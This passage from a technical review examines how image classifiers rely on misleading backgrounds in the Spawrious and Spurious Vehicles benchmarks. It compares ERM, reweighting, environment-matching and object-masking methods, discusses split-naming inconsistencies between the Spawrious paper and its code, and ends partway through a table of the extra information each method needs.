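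Lynch and colleagues found O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard while trying out ways to build the correlations. They used these two splits for early experiments and tuning, and later reused the tuned settings on the other four. They found those four with a random search of 20 trials for each kind of correlation. They then assigned the difficulty levels based on how well a classifier trained with ERM performed, and they say they have no theory to explain why one split is harder than another.

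Twenty trials cover only about 0.3% of the 6,480 possible one-to-one splits. That total comes from multiplying the six choices for the shared background, the 120 ways to assign four of the remaining five backgrounds to the breeds, and the nine ways to move every background to a different breed in the test. For many-to-many splits, there are only 90 ways to choose the two background pairs if the breed pairs stay fixed. So "Hard" means hard compared with the splits that Lynch and colleagues tried, and much harder ones may exist.

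The ranking also depends on the network and the training. Lynch and colleagues found M2M-Hard harder than M2M-Medium with a ResNet18, but easier with the larger ResNet50, where ERM scored 58.7% on M2M-Hard and 53.1% on M2M-Medium. Roder and Schweighofer's ResNet50, trained with ERM in 2026, scored 80.8% on O2O-Medium and 87.9% on O2O-Hard. The level names are therefore safer to treat as labels for particular splits than as a scale of difficulty.

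O2O-Medium also has a different structure from the other two one-to-one splits:

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in test |
|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | mountain | jungle |
| Dachshund | beach | dirt |
| Labrador | dirt | beach |
| Corgi | jungle | snow |

The shared background is the desert. Corgis appear in snow in the test set, but no training image has a snow background. The mountains that appear with bulldogs in training are missing from the test set. A correlation with a background that never appears is undefined, so the split doesn't strictly meet the one-to-one definition.

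A background-only classifier would get all the bulldogs, dachshunds and labradors wrong here, but it would have learned nothing about snow. If it guessed at random there, it would get a quarter of the corgis right and score 6.25% overall. Mistakes on the corgis may therefore come from an unfamiliar background rather than a link between breed and background learned in training. The other two splits, O2O-Easy and O2O-Hard, don't have this problem because every test background appeared mainly with another breed in training.

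### Which many-to-many split is the hard one?

Anyone comparing many-to-many results has to check which split the researchers used. Roder and Schweighofer noticed that the paper and the official code for Spawrious use different names for the three levels:

| Training backgrounds of bulldogs and dachshunds | Training backgrounds of labradors and corgis | Level in the paper | Level in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
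| dirt, jungle | snow, beach | Easy | Hard |
| desert, mountain | dirt, jungle | Medium | Easy |
| beach, snow | mountain, desert | Hard | Medium |

All three names differ, so an "M2M-Hard" score could come from either of two splits. Roder and Schweighofer follow the code. The one-to-one splits are the same in both places.

The paper also appears to be inconsistent about M2M-Hard. As an example of an error on this split, Lynch and colleagues show a bulldog in the snow that their classifier labelled a labrador, and they note that labradors were paired with snow in training. But in their list of splits, M2M-Hard has bulldogs and dachshunds in the snow during training, and bulldogs in the desert and on mountains during testing. The picture doesn't fit that split, but it does fit the one named hard in the code.

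The accuracies also support the code's names for the splits. In the experiments of Roder and Schweighofer, ERM scored 93.0%, 80.4% and 74.9% on the splits that the code calls easy, medium and hard. Under the paper's names, the easy split would have the lowest score and the medium split the highest. The paper's list is probably mislabelled, and the reported results probably follow the code. An average over all three splits is the same under either naming.

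A smaller difference between the paper and the code is how they arrange the environments. For M2M-Hard, the paper puts both bulldogs and dachshunds on the beach in environment 1 and in the snow in environment 2. The code reverses the order for dachshunds, so the two breeds never share a background within an environment. This difference matters for methods that compare environments, because under the paper's arrangement no link between a background and a breed changes from one environment to the other. It has no effect when a researcher combines the environments.

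### Varying the strength

Spawrious has only two strengths of one-to-one correlation, 97% and 87%, one for each training environment. Researchers normally train on both environments together, so the published scores don't separate the effects of the two strengths. The many-to-many splits and Spurious Vehicles each have only one strength. Researchers therefore can't use either benchmark to measure how quickly a classifier's accuracy falls as the correlation gets stronger, or to find out whether there is a level below which the background does little harm.

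If a share μ of each breed has its own background and the rest have a shared one, a classifier that uses only the background would have a training accuracy of μ + (1 − μ)/4. The correlation would be √(3μ/(4 − μ)). At μ = 50%, the accuracy is 62.5% and the correlation is 0.65. Both correlation strengths in Spawrious are near the top of the range, so a classifier that depends on the background does well in training at either one.

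A series of this kind wouldn't require any new images. The two percentages are constants in the code from Lynch and colleagues, and the full collection has enough pictures of every breed on every background for them to be set to any other values.

Researchers have also controlled the strength of such correlations in other kinds of data. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses Spurious-Motif, a benchmark of artificial graphs (networks of points and links). Each graph contains a motif that determines its class and a base that doesn't. A number b controls how often the base matches the class. The experiments use training sets with b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a test set with b = 1/3, which removes the correlation. Each dataset has 18,000 graphs, so researchers can compare correlation strengths without changing the amount of data.

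For images, the closest example is *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024). It blends two backgrounds at different levels to vary how much the background reveals about the class, then fine-tunes a ResNet50 on the blended images and tests it on unmodified ones. It also calculates how much information about the class comes only from the background, and finds that worst-group accuracy falls as this amount rises.

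This suggests that the effect of the correlation varies gradually with its strength. But blending also changes how the training images look, which could itself affect accuracy on ordinary test images. A series of generated datasets that differ only in the number of images in each group could avoid this problem, but published experiments of that kind are hard to find.

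## How much do ordinarily trained classifiers rely on the background?

At the correlation strengths used in Spawrious, networks trained with ERM misclassify many dogs when the backgrounds change, though far fewer than a background-only classifier would. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on each split. In-distribution accuracy was 98–99%. With changed backgrounds, a ResNet50's accuracy ranged from 53.1% (M2M-Medium) to 83.8% (M2M-Easy), with a mean of 70.2% over the six splits. The smaller ResNet18 averaged 63.1%.

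They also tried ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. It averaged only 59.4%, even though it was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Roder and Schweighofer found the same ordering on Waterbirds, where ERM reached 63.1% worst-group accuracy with a ViT and 74.9% with a ResNet50. They converted the ResNet50's training settings for the ViT by a general rule instead of tuning them again, so some of that gap may have nothing to do with backgrounds.

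Random guessing would score 25% on the Spawrious tests, and a background-only classifier would score close to zero. Even the ResNet18's lowest result, 47.0%, is well above both. This is more surprising for the many-to-many splits, where a network could fit the training data by using the background to choose the pair of breeds. A network that did this would get every test image wrong. The ResNet50 got more than half of the test images right on every split, so it must have learned to tell a bulldog from both a labrador and a dachshund. Pretraining probably helped, since ImageNet's classes include many dog breeds.

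### Three sets of results

Roder and Schweighofer trained their own ResNet50 with ERM on all six splits, as did Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Both teams report worst-group and average accuracy.

| Split | Average, Lynch and colleagues | Average, Liu and colleagues | Average, Roder and Schweighofer | Worst group, Liu and colleagues | Worst group, Roder and Schweighofer |
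|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 77.5% | 85.5% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| O2O-Medium | 76.6% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 34.5% |
| O2O-Hard | 71.3% | 82.0% | 87.9% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| M2M-Easy | 83.8% | 89.5% | 93.0% | 72.9% | 81.1% |
| M2M-Medium | 53.1% | 74.5% | 80.4% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| M2M-Hard | 58.7% | 70.7% | 74.9% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 70.2% | 79.8% | 85.1% | 64.9% | 63.1% |

The most lopsided result is 34.5% on O2O-Medium. A one-to-one test has four groups of equal size, one for each breed, so the other three breeds must have averaged

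(4 × 80.8 − 34.5)/3 = 96.2%.

Nearly all the errors came from one breed, which Roder and Schweighofer don't name. The network therefore did well on at least two of the three breeds with a misleading background. The breed it failed on could be the corgis, whose snow background is unfamiliar rather than misleading.

On M2M-Hard the errors are more widespread. The test has eight groups, and the seven better ones averaged about 78%.

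### Why do the averages differ by 15 points?

The three groups used the same kind of network, training method and images, but their mean accuracies range from 70.2% to 85.1%. Some of the obvious explanations don't account for this difference.

The researchers measured different things. Lynch and colleagues report accuracy on the whole test set, so the table compares their scores with the other studies' average accuracies. Comparing them with worst-group accuracies would make the studies' results look much more similar than they are.

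The mismatched names of the many-to-many splits can't explain the gap either, because the mean over all three is 65.2% for Lynch and colleagues and 82.8% for Roder and Schweighofer. The means for the one-to-one splits are 75.1% and 87.3%.

The choice of tuning split cannot explain the gap either. Both groups tuned their settings on O2O-Easy, and their results on that split still differ by almost 16 points.

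The difference in tuning is a more likely explanation. Lynch and colleagues tried 20 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and chose among the trained models by their accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. This accuracy is a poor guide because every model scores 98–99%. Roder and Schweighofer tuned by hand, starting from settings that had worked in earlier research. They trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, used softened labels that set the target slightly below full confidence, and stopped training early based on validation accuracy. Early stopping might preserve more of what the network had originally learned about dogs, but they didn't test this.

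Liu and colleagues set aside 10% of the images in each test group for validation, and they appear to have stopped training when worst-group accuracy on those images was highest. This let them see how well a model handled the changed backgrounds before choosing it, an advantage that neither of the other groups describes. Yet their averages are lower than those of Roder and Schweighofer on all six splits, so the high scores from 2026 don't depend on this advantage. Selecting for the worst group may explain the odd result on O2O-Medium, where Liu and colleagues have the lower average but a worst-group accuracy 29 points higher.

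Some of the difference between the reported scores is also due to chance. Lynch and colleagues print margins of ±0.01 to ±0.09 beside their ResNet50 percentages for ERM. These are probably fractions, meaning 1 to 9 percentage points, because the other two groups found that average accuracy varied by 0.4 to 2.6 points between runs. The O2O-Hard score has the largest margin and is therefore especially imprecise. But chance alone probably doesn't explain why the 2023 averages are the lowest of the three on every split, since random variation should raise some scores and lower others.

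None of the studies varies these choices one at a time, so the cause of the gap remains unknown. A new method that scores 80% on Spawrious would be far above the 2023 ERM result but below the 2026 one, so only an ERM result from the same study is a fair baseline.

The worst-group results agree much better, at least for the harder many-to-many splits. Both teams that measured ERM's worst-group accuracy on M2M-Medium and M2M-Hard found that it was only 51–53%.

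Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024), in *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, trained only the last layer of a pretrained ResNet18, the layer that uses the network's features to choose a breed. With ERM, its worst-group accuracy averaged 50.5% on the one-to-one splits, well below the 65–71% of the fully trained ResNet50s. On the many-to-many splits it averaged 62.5%, about the same as their 59–61%. This suggests that a network can go wrong on Spawrious without learning anything new about deserts or snow, because the features it learned from ImageNet already describe the background and a new last layer can use them. However, the scores could also be lower because those features distinguish the breeds poorly, and the ResNet18 is a smaller network than the ResNet50s.

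### Is the reliance stronger on Spurious Vehicles?

ERM did far worse on Spurious Vehicles than on the hardest many-to-many split of Spawrious, where Roder and Schweighofer's ResNet50 averaged 74.9% accuracy. On Spurious Vehicles, they report an average accuracy of 37.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 9.5% over three training runs. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.6 and 11.1 points respectively. Accuracy was also low outside the worst group, as the other seven test groups averaged only about 42%.

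The car and dog datasets differ in several ways besides their subject, and each of these differences could lower the score. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that networks rely on context more when they classify cars than when they classify dogs.

Spurious Vehicles has 2,048 images for training and validation together, about a twelfth of the 25,344 in a Spawrious split. The four types of vehicle might also be harder to tell apart than the four breeds, since an SUV and a minivan have much the same outline and the generator may have drawn some vehicles that fit neither label well. Neither problem makes the task impossible to learn, because methods that separate each vehicle from its background and use the result to make new training images reached 95–96% on the same test. The images therefore contain enough information to identify the vehicles, and most of the labels must be right.

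Dataset size could still matter. The successful methods generate many extra training images from the original ones, and ERM was trained without them. A small dataset could also cause the reliance on context. If a network needs more examples to learn the shape of a minivan than to recognize a highway, then with few images it will learn the highway first, and learning the shape will then reduce the training loss very little.

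There is good evidence that context misled the networks. When Roder and Schweighofer added heavy augmentation, which blends training images and changes their colors, average accuracy fell to 11.8%. A classifier that had learned nothing useful would score 25% on a balanced test with four classes, however it distributed its guesses. To score well below that, a classifier has to use something that consistently indicates the wrong class, and the swapped contexts are the obvious candidate. Plain ERM scored above 25%, so its result alone doesn't support the same argument, but its training images had the same misleading contexts.

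The reason the effect is so much larger than on Spawrious is less clear. FLUX.1-schnell's roads and city streets may be easier to recognize than Stable Diffusion's beaches and jungles. ImageNet pretraining may also help more with dog breeds than with types of car. The training settings were close to those for Spawrious, although the new dataset is much smaller. Roder and Schweighofer don't give in-distribution accuracy for the vehicles, which would show whether ERM had learned to distinguish them at all.

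Training on only 256 images from each group of a many-to-many Spawrious split would test whether dataset size alone could explain the vehicle result. If accuracy fell to around 40%, it could. If accuracy stayed near 75%, the explanation would have to be the vehicles, their contexts or the generator.

### Telling context errors from breed confusion

A low score on a swapped test could mean that the background misled the classifier, or that the classifier can't tell the breeds apart very well. A confusion matrix helps distinguish these explanations. It has a row for each true breed and a column for each predicted breed, and each cell counts the images with that combination.

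Here is an invented matrix for a many-to-many test with 100 images of each breed. The test pairs bulldogs with dachshunds and labradors with corgis, as Spawrious does.

| True breed | Predicted bulldog | Predicted dachshund | Predicted labrador | Predicted corgi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 70 | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Dachshund | 5 | 68 | 9 | 18 |
| Labrador | 17 | 8 | 72 | 3 |
| Corgi | 10 | 16 | 4 | 70 |

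The classifier labels 280 of the 400 images correctly, or 70%. In 104 of its 120 errors, it picks a breed from the wrong pair, such as labeling a bulldog as a labrador. The other 16 errors are within the correct pair. A misleading background produces this pattern because it is associated with the wrong pair.

Each dog has three possible wrong labels, two of which belong to the other pair of breeds. If the 120 errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels, 80 would therefore put a dog in the other pair. The actual number was 104, or 87%.

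Even that excess could have another cause. Corgis and dachshunds belong to different pairs, but both have short legs and long bodies. A classifier that often confused them would make many errors across the pairs on any background. This resemblance may partly explain the numbers for dachshunds and corgis in the matrix (18 and 16).

A researcher could check by testing the same classifier on backgrounds that neither pair had in training. Each many-to-many split uses only four of the six backgrounds, and Spawrious has images of every breed on the other two. Suppose the invented classifier labeled 6% of dogs as a breed from the other pair on those backgrounds, compared with 26% on the swapped ones. The 20-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the errors due to the misleading background, though a little too low if the unfamiliar backgrounds caused some of the 6%.

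One-to-one tests allow a more specific prediction because the background suggests one particular breed. In O2O-Hard, a classifier that relies on the background should mislabel bulldogs as dachshunds, dachshunds as labradors, labradors as corgis and corgis as bulldogs. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong breeds, only a third would follow this pattern.

Lynch and colleagues published confusion matrices for their ERM models. The most common error on O2O-Hard was labeling dachshunds as labradors, which is one of the four kinds of error expected if the models relied on the background. This is modest evidence on its own, because there are 12 possible kinds of error, so one of those four would be the most common a third of the time by chance. The share of all errors that fit the pattern would be a better measure, but Lynch and colleagues discuss only the most common error.

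The other evidence is two pictures of misclassified bulldogs, one in front of mountains and one in snow. The classifier labeled the bulldog in snow a labrador. If the training split was the one in the released code, corgis appeared in snow as often as labradors did, so the snow can explain why the classifier chose one of those two breeds, but not why it chose labrador over corgi.

Both pictures are consistent with the background having caused the error, but Lynch and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they can't show how common such errors are. Some breeds being more common in the training data can't explain the errors, because every breed has the same number of training images.

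### What does a drop in accuracy measure?

On M2M-Medium, the accuracy of Lynch and colleagues' ResNet50 fell from 98–99% on familiar backgrounds to 53.1% on swapped ones. This drop of about 45 points is the additional share of images that the network gets wrong when the backgrounds change, and it doesn't mean that the background accounts for 45% of the network's decision.

A simplified model with two classes shows why. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence d from the dog and evidence c from the background, and answers correctly when the total is above zero. On familiar backgrounds the total is d + c. On swapped backgrounds it is d − c, so the classifier is right only when d is greater than c. Let c be the same for every picture, as a measure of how much weight the background has. Some dogs are easier to recognize than others, so let d follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation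 of 1. These are the accuracies on swapped backgrounds:

| Weight of the background (c) | Dogs easy to recognize (average d = 3) | Dogs harder to recognize (average d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 15.9% |

On familiar backgrounds, accuracy is at least 97.7% in every case, so one can infer almost nothing about c from in-distribution accuracy. Equal increases in c also have very different effects on test accuracy. With easy dogs, it falls about 2 points as c goes from 0 to 1 and 34 points as c goes from 2 to 3. A classifier can therefore give the background some weight and lose little accuracy on the test.

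The two columns differ only in how recognizable the dogs are. At c = 2 the background has the same weight in both, yet accuracy falls by about 16 points in one and 50 in the other. So if a network scores lower on M2M-Medium than on M2M-Easy, we can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the network gives the M2M-Medium backgrounds more weight or the generator drew the dogs less clearly in them.

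Liu and colleagues ran a control on Waterbirds that partly separates errors caused by the background from other errors. On a version in which every training bird has its matching background, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 46.4%. When they removed the backgrounds from both the training and the test images, it rose to 83.0%. The background therefore accounts for about 37 of the 54 points between 46.4% and a perfect score. Without backgrounds, the network still misclassified 17% of the birds in the worst group.

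This split is only approximate, since a network that never sees a background also has to learn more about birds. On the usual version of Waterbirds, the same control scored 85.6%. Several robustness methods that kept the backgrounds scored higher, so the control's score isn't a strict upper limit, though Liu and colleagues suspect that those methods have overfitted to the benchmark. The control would be easy to repeat on Spawrious, because SAM3 can outline nearly every dog.

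## Which robustness methods reduce the reliance, and why do others fail?

The most effective methods on Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles separate the object from its background and train the classifier on new combinations of the two. Methods that only reweight the training images can help on the one-to-one splits, where some training images have an uninformative background. On the many-to-many splits, they rarely beat ERM, and several do worse.

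### Changing how much each image counts

GroupDRO trains a classifier f to do well on its worst group instead of on average. Let L_g(f) be the average loss on group g and q_g the weight of that group, with all the weights adding up to 1. The objective is

min over f of [ max over q of Σ q_g L_g(f) ].

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the weights move gradually. Yadav and colleagues, who use GroupDRO as the last step of their own method, give the update as

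q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h),

where η is a small step size. With η = 0.01, a group with a loss of 2.0 gains about 2% in weight at each update relative to a group with a loss of 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, it would have nearly seven times the other group's weight after 100 updates.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network with ERM, then freezes its features and retrains only the last layer on data with equally many images from each group. The idea is that ordinary training already produces features for both the dog and the background, so changing how the last layer combines them may be enough. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) also retrains only the last layer, but without group labels. It gives more weight to images that the ERM network classifies badly, in the hope that many of these go against the correlation.

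### Comparing environments

CORAL penalises differences between the network's features in different environments. If μ_e is the mean of the features in environment e and C_e their covariance, the penalty for two environments is roughly

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖².

If each feature equals 1 when a particular background or breed is in the picture and 0 otherwise, the beach feature in O2O-Easy has a mean of 0.03 in environment 1 and 0.13 in environment 2. The desert feature has means of 0.2425 and 0.2175. The breed features have a mean of 0.25 in both environments, so the first term of the penalty discourages background features but not breed features.

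Many-to-many splits are harder for CORAL. In the split where bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle, each background makes up a quarter of both environments, so the means are equal. The covariance between "dirt" and "bulldog" is 0.1875 in environment 1, where every dirt picture shows a bulldog, and −0.0625 in environment 2, where none does. CORAL penalises that difference. But it does not penalise a single feature for "dirt or jungle", which is the misleading one in the test, because that feature has the same mean and the same covariance with every breed in both environments.

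MMD-AAE and CausIRL also compare the environments and have the same problem. MMD-AAE uses a more sensitive measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the features. It also adds an autoencoder trained against an adversary. CausIRL penalises a single distance between mixtures of features from the environments.

IRM looks for features φ and a classifier w on top of them that minimise

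Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w must be optimal for φ in every environment e,

and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The shortcut classifier, which chooses the pair of breeds from the background and the breed within the pair from the dog, makes no errors in either environment, so IRM's condition doesn't exclude it.

### The 2023 comparison

Lynch and colleagues tested six methods when they released Spawrious. These are average accuracies on the tests with changed backgrounds:

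| Method | ResNet18, six splits | ResNet50, six splits | ResNet50, M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.09% | 70.16% | 58.70% |
| GroupDRO | 63.53% | 72.56% | 60.86% |
| IRM | 60.57% | 71.94% | 60.93% |
| CORAL | 70.75% | 77.46% | 67.97% |
| CausIRL | 70.52% | 77.20% | 68.93% |
| MMD-AAE | 71.93% | 70.20% | 54.39% |

With a ResNet50, CORAL had the highest printed average, but its lead is uncertain. CausIRL's average is printed as 77.20%, but its six printed scores average 77.70%, which would put it just ahead of CORAL. No method reached 70% on M2M-Hard with the ResNet50. MMD-AAE was the best method with a ResNet18 but did no better than ERM with a ResNet50.

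GroupDRO could do little to rebalance the data in this experiment. Lynch and colleagues used the implementation in DomainBed, a shared code library, where the groups are the training environments instead of combinations of breed and background. With a one-to-one split, GroupDRO could at most put all its weight on environment 2, where 13% of the images have the shared background, compared with 8% across both environments.

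CORAL's lead over ERM has since shrunk from 7.3 points in 2023 to 0.8 points in 2026, when Roder and Schweighofer reported averages over the six splits of 85.9% for CORAL and 85.1% for ERM. One possible reason is that the ERM baseline was much stronger the second time. Another is that Roder and Schweighofer had CORAL match features across backgrounds instead of environments. If every desert picture shows a bulldog and every snow picture a corgi, making the features of desert and snow pictures alike also removes some of the difference between bulldogs and corgis.

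### Separating the object from its background

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg proposed a more direct approach in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021). It needs a mask of the object in every training image, and uses it to make two new images. One keeps the object and replaces the background, and the other keeps the background and paints over the object. In outline, the loss is

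−log p(y | x) − α log p(y | x⁺) − β log(1 − p(y | x⁻)),

where x is the original image, x⁺ the one with a new background, x⁻ the one without the object, and α and β are weights. For a bulldog on dirt, x⁻ is an empty stretch of dirt, and the last term raises the loss if the network still answers "bulldog". The network therefore gets a direct penalty for linking dirt with bulldogs, even if the training set has no picture of a bulldog anywhere else.

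Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap method needs masks for only a few hundred images. It uses these masks to train a small detection network that divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid and predicts which cells contain part of the object. In a Spawrious image, each cell is 14 pixels wide.

A strict threshold on the predictions then selects the cells to cut out as the dog, so that little background comes with it. A looser threshold selects the cells to remove from the background, since an ear left behind could lead the infilling model to draw another dog. AOT-GAN, a model that fills in missing parts of pictures, completes the background.

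During training, the program picks a dog at random, picks one of the four breeds at random, and takes a background from an image of that breed. It rotates, resizes and moves the dog, pastes it onto the background, and trains the classifier on the result with ordinary ERM. Choosing backgrounds by breed makes background labels unnecessary, because breed and background are strongly correlated in the original images.

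One split pairs bulldogs with dirt and jungle. For these bulldogs, half the time the program picks labrador or corgi as the breed that determines the new background, so half of them now stand in snow or on a beach. Every breed becomes equally common on every background, so a classifier that uses only the background would get 25% of the new training images right.

The pasted pictures don't have to look convincing. On Waterbirds, filling the hole with the average colour of the background instead of using AOT-GAN lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Accurate masks mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when Roder and Schweighofer trained the detector on labels that left out the birds' edges, whereas labels that included some extra background did little harm.

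### The 2026 comparison

Roder and Schweighofer compared these two methods with several of the older ones. The table gives worst-group accuracies, and those in the first two columns are averages over three splits.

| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many | M2M-Hard alone | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1% | 61.0% | 51.3% | 9.5% |
| GroupDRO | 75.6% | 57.3% | 47.1% | 4.8% |
| DFR | 66.4% | 54.9% | 39.1% | 9.2% |
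| AFR | 56.7% | 51.0% | 41.3% | 0.1% |
| CORAL | 68.4% | 61.7% | 49.8% | 4.7% |
| Chang and colleagues | 79.5% | 78.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 80.9% | 78.3% | 64.3% | 87.2% |

The gap is widest on Spurious Vehicles, where the two methods that use masks score above 87% and all the others score below 10%. The difference between the two mask methods is too small to matter. On M2M-Hard, AutoBackSwap's score had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across runs.

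GroupDRO's results depend on the type of correlation. It beat ERM by about 10 points on the one-to-one splits and trailed it by about 4 points on the many-to-many splits. The methods did about equally well only on O2O-Easy, although Roder and Schweighofer write that this was true of the one-to-one splits in general. On O2O-Medium, worst-group accuracy ranged from 31.7% for AFR to 72.5% for AutoBackSwap.

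### Why weights can't replace missing images

The M2M-Hard split that Roder and Schweighofer used is the one with bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt and in the jungle, and it has eight training groups. Compare a breed classifier, which recognises all four breeds, with the shortcut classifier that IRM's condition allows. Both can classify every training image correctly and with full confidence. Their loss is then zero in all eight groups, so

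Σ q_g L_g = 0

for both of them, whatever the weights are. No weighting can make training prefer the breed classifier, although it would score 100% on the test and the shortcut classifier 0%. A group such as bulldogs in snow would distinguish them, but it has no training images, so it has no loss and doesn't appear in the sum.

Upweighting gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. In the three many-to-many splits, all eight groups have 3,168 images, so every image gets the same weight and upweighting is identical to ERM. Liu and colleagues report the same scores for both. On the one-to-one splits, upweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 78.4% to 87.4% on Easy, from 63.4% to 67.9% on Medium and from 71.1% to 75.9% on Hard.

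The one-to-one test groups are missing from training too, but the shared background makes up for this in part. In O2O-Easy, the beach pictures are 8% of the training set and contain all four breeds. Giving the eight training groups equal weight raises the beach pictures' share to 50%, and the accuracy of a background-only classifier falls from 94% to

0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, or 62.5%.

Learning to tell all four breeds apart now reduces the loss much more. But the network could also reach zero loss in every group by distinguishing breeds only on the beach and using the background everywhere else. The shared background therefore makes a better outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on O2O-Medium was still only 54.9%.

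DFR has the same difficulty as upweighting on the many-to-many splits, because a balanced sample of the training images contains the same eight groups. It is less clear whether DFR does harm. On M2M-Hard, Roder and Schweighofer found that its worst-group accuracy was 12 points below ERM's, while Liu and colleagues found that it was 3 points above, at 54.1%.

AFR depends on ERM's errors including images that go against the correlation. If there are none, the errors are just difficult pictures, perhaps of a small or partly hidden dog. The background is particularly useful for classifying those, so giving them more weight could even increase the reliance on it. Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second network with extra weight on the first one's errors, also did worse than ERM on M2M-Hard, with 45.2% against 50.7% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The lack of early stopping may also have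 lowered AFR's scores, since AFR was the only method that Roder and Schweighofer trained without it.

One result from Liu and colleagues, for Correct-n-Contrast (CnC), doesn't fit this pattern. CnC also starts from the errors of an ERM network, but then trains a new network to give images of the same class similar features. It reached 78.7% on M2M-Hard without masks or group labels for the training images. This doesn't contradict the argument about weights, which is only that the training loss can't favour the breed classifier, since a method may favour it for some other reason. But comparing bulldogs on dirt with bulldogs in the jungle gives the network no obvious reason to ignore what those two backgrounds have in common, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why CnC did so well.

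### When augmentation makes things worse

Roder and Schweighofer also trained ERM with three common augmentations at once. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a blend of a bulldog and a corgi might be labelled half bulldog and half corgi. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to the area each image covers. ColorJitter randomly changes the colours and brightness.

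Augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy on all six splits, although it was expected to help. Mean worst-group accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 22.9% on the one-to-one splits and from 61.0% to 33.0% on the many-to-many splits. Even on O2O-Easy, where ERM had an average accuracy of 93.3%, the augmented version scored 45.8%.

Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the augmentations lower accuracy by strengthening the network's bias towards the background, but they didn't test this. Poor learning doesn't seem to be the cause. On Waterbirds, where augmentation also lowered accuracy, networks trained with and without it did about equally well on validation images.

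CutMix could plausibly have that effect. A rectangle from a picture of a bulldog in the desert may contain only sand, yet it adds "bulldog" to the label of the new image, which teaches the network to link sand with bulldogs. Mixup seems less likely to be responsible. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) lists two versions of it at 88.5% and 88.6% on Spawrious, compared with 77.5% for ERM. Training with each augmentation separately would be an easy way to check.

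### Finding the dog with a pretrained model

Two other recent methods avoid hand-drawn masks by using models that can already locate a dog. Liu and colleagues' method, SupER, relies on the superclass, a broader category that includes all the classes ("dog" for Spawrious). CLIP, a model that matches images with text, provides a map of the pixels that matter most for the phrase "a dog".

SupER divides the network's features into two parts, each with its own breed classifier. For each classifier, it computes a map of the pixels that affect the answer. It then adds the penalty

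‖M − A_dog‖² + ‖(1 − M) − A_rest‖²,

where A_dog and A_rest are the two maps. This pushes one classifier to use the dog and the other to use everything else. After training, Liu and colleagues discard the second classifier. The word "dog" can't reveal the breed, because it fits every image, so any associations that CLIP has between particular breeds and places should do less harm.

They also give a mathematical reason for discarding the background features. In their linear model, a feature with p dimensions determines the answer, while an irrelevant feature of the same size has a correlation of ρ with it in training and none in the test. If the features are equally variable in both, a regression on the relevant feature alone has an expected extra test error of σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n the number of training examples. Using both features raises it to

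2σ²p / (n(1 − ρ²)).

At ρ = 0.95 this is about 20 times as much. However, both errors disappear as n grows, so the model doesn't describe a network that relies on the background because the background is easier to learn.

SupER's worst-group accuracy averaged 82.9% over the six splits of Spawrious, compared with 64.9% for ERM, and its lowest score was 79.9%, on M2M-Hard. AutoBackSwap scored 64.3% on that split, and ERM did about equally well in both studies. But the comparison favours SupER, because Liu and colleagues chose its settings separately for each split and took their validation images from the test groups. For M2M-Hard, these included about 317 images from each group missing from training.

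SupER's reported lead over the best competing method on M2M-Hard is 25.8 points. That holds for the methods in the paper's main table, but the full results include CnC, which is only 1.2 points behind. SupER's advantage over CnC is much larger on M2M-Medium, where SupER scores 83.4% and CnC 62.5%.

Janouskova and colleagues use OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a text description, to crop each image to the dog, then train and test the classifier on the crops. A ResNet50 trained on whole images scored 80.9% on Spawrious, and one trained on crops scored 96.4%. They don't name the split, but the scores they list for older methods match the 2023 scores for O2O-Easy. On that split, Roder and Schweighofer got 93.3% with ERM and 95.8% with AutoBackSwap, so the improvement from cropping looks large partly because the 80.9% baseline was low.

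Cropping removes useful context along with the misleading kind. On a dataset of fungi, where the surroundings help to identify the species, it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Janouskova and colleagues therefore combine the two classifiers. They accept the answer from the crop if

w · p_crop > w₁ · p_full,

and otherwise use the answer from the whole image. Each p is a classifier's confidence in its answer, w is the detector's score for the chosen box, and w₁ is the highest score of any box in the picture. This raised accuracy on the fungi slightly above that of the whole-image classifier. On Spawrious, though, it reduced the ResNet50's score from 96.4% to 91.9%, because the whole-image classifier can be confident and wrong.

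### How much extra information do the methods use?

The table lists what each method needs in addition to images with class labels.

| Method | Extra information for training |
|---|---|
| AFR | none |
| GroupDRO, CORAL | the background label of every image |
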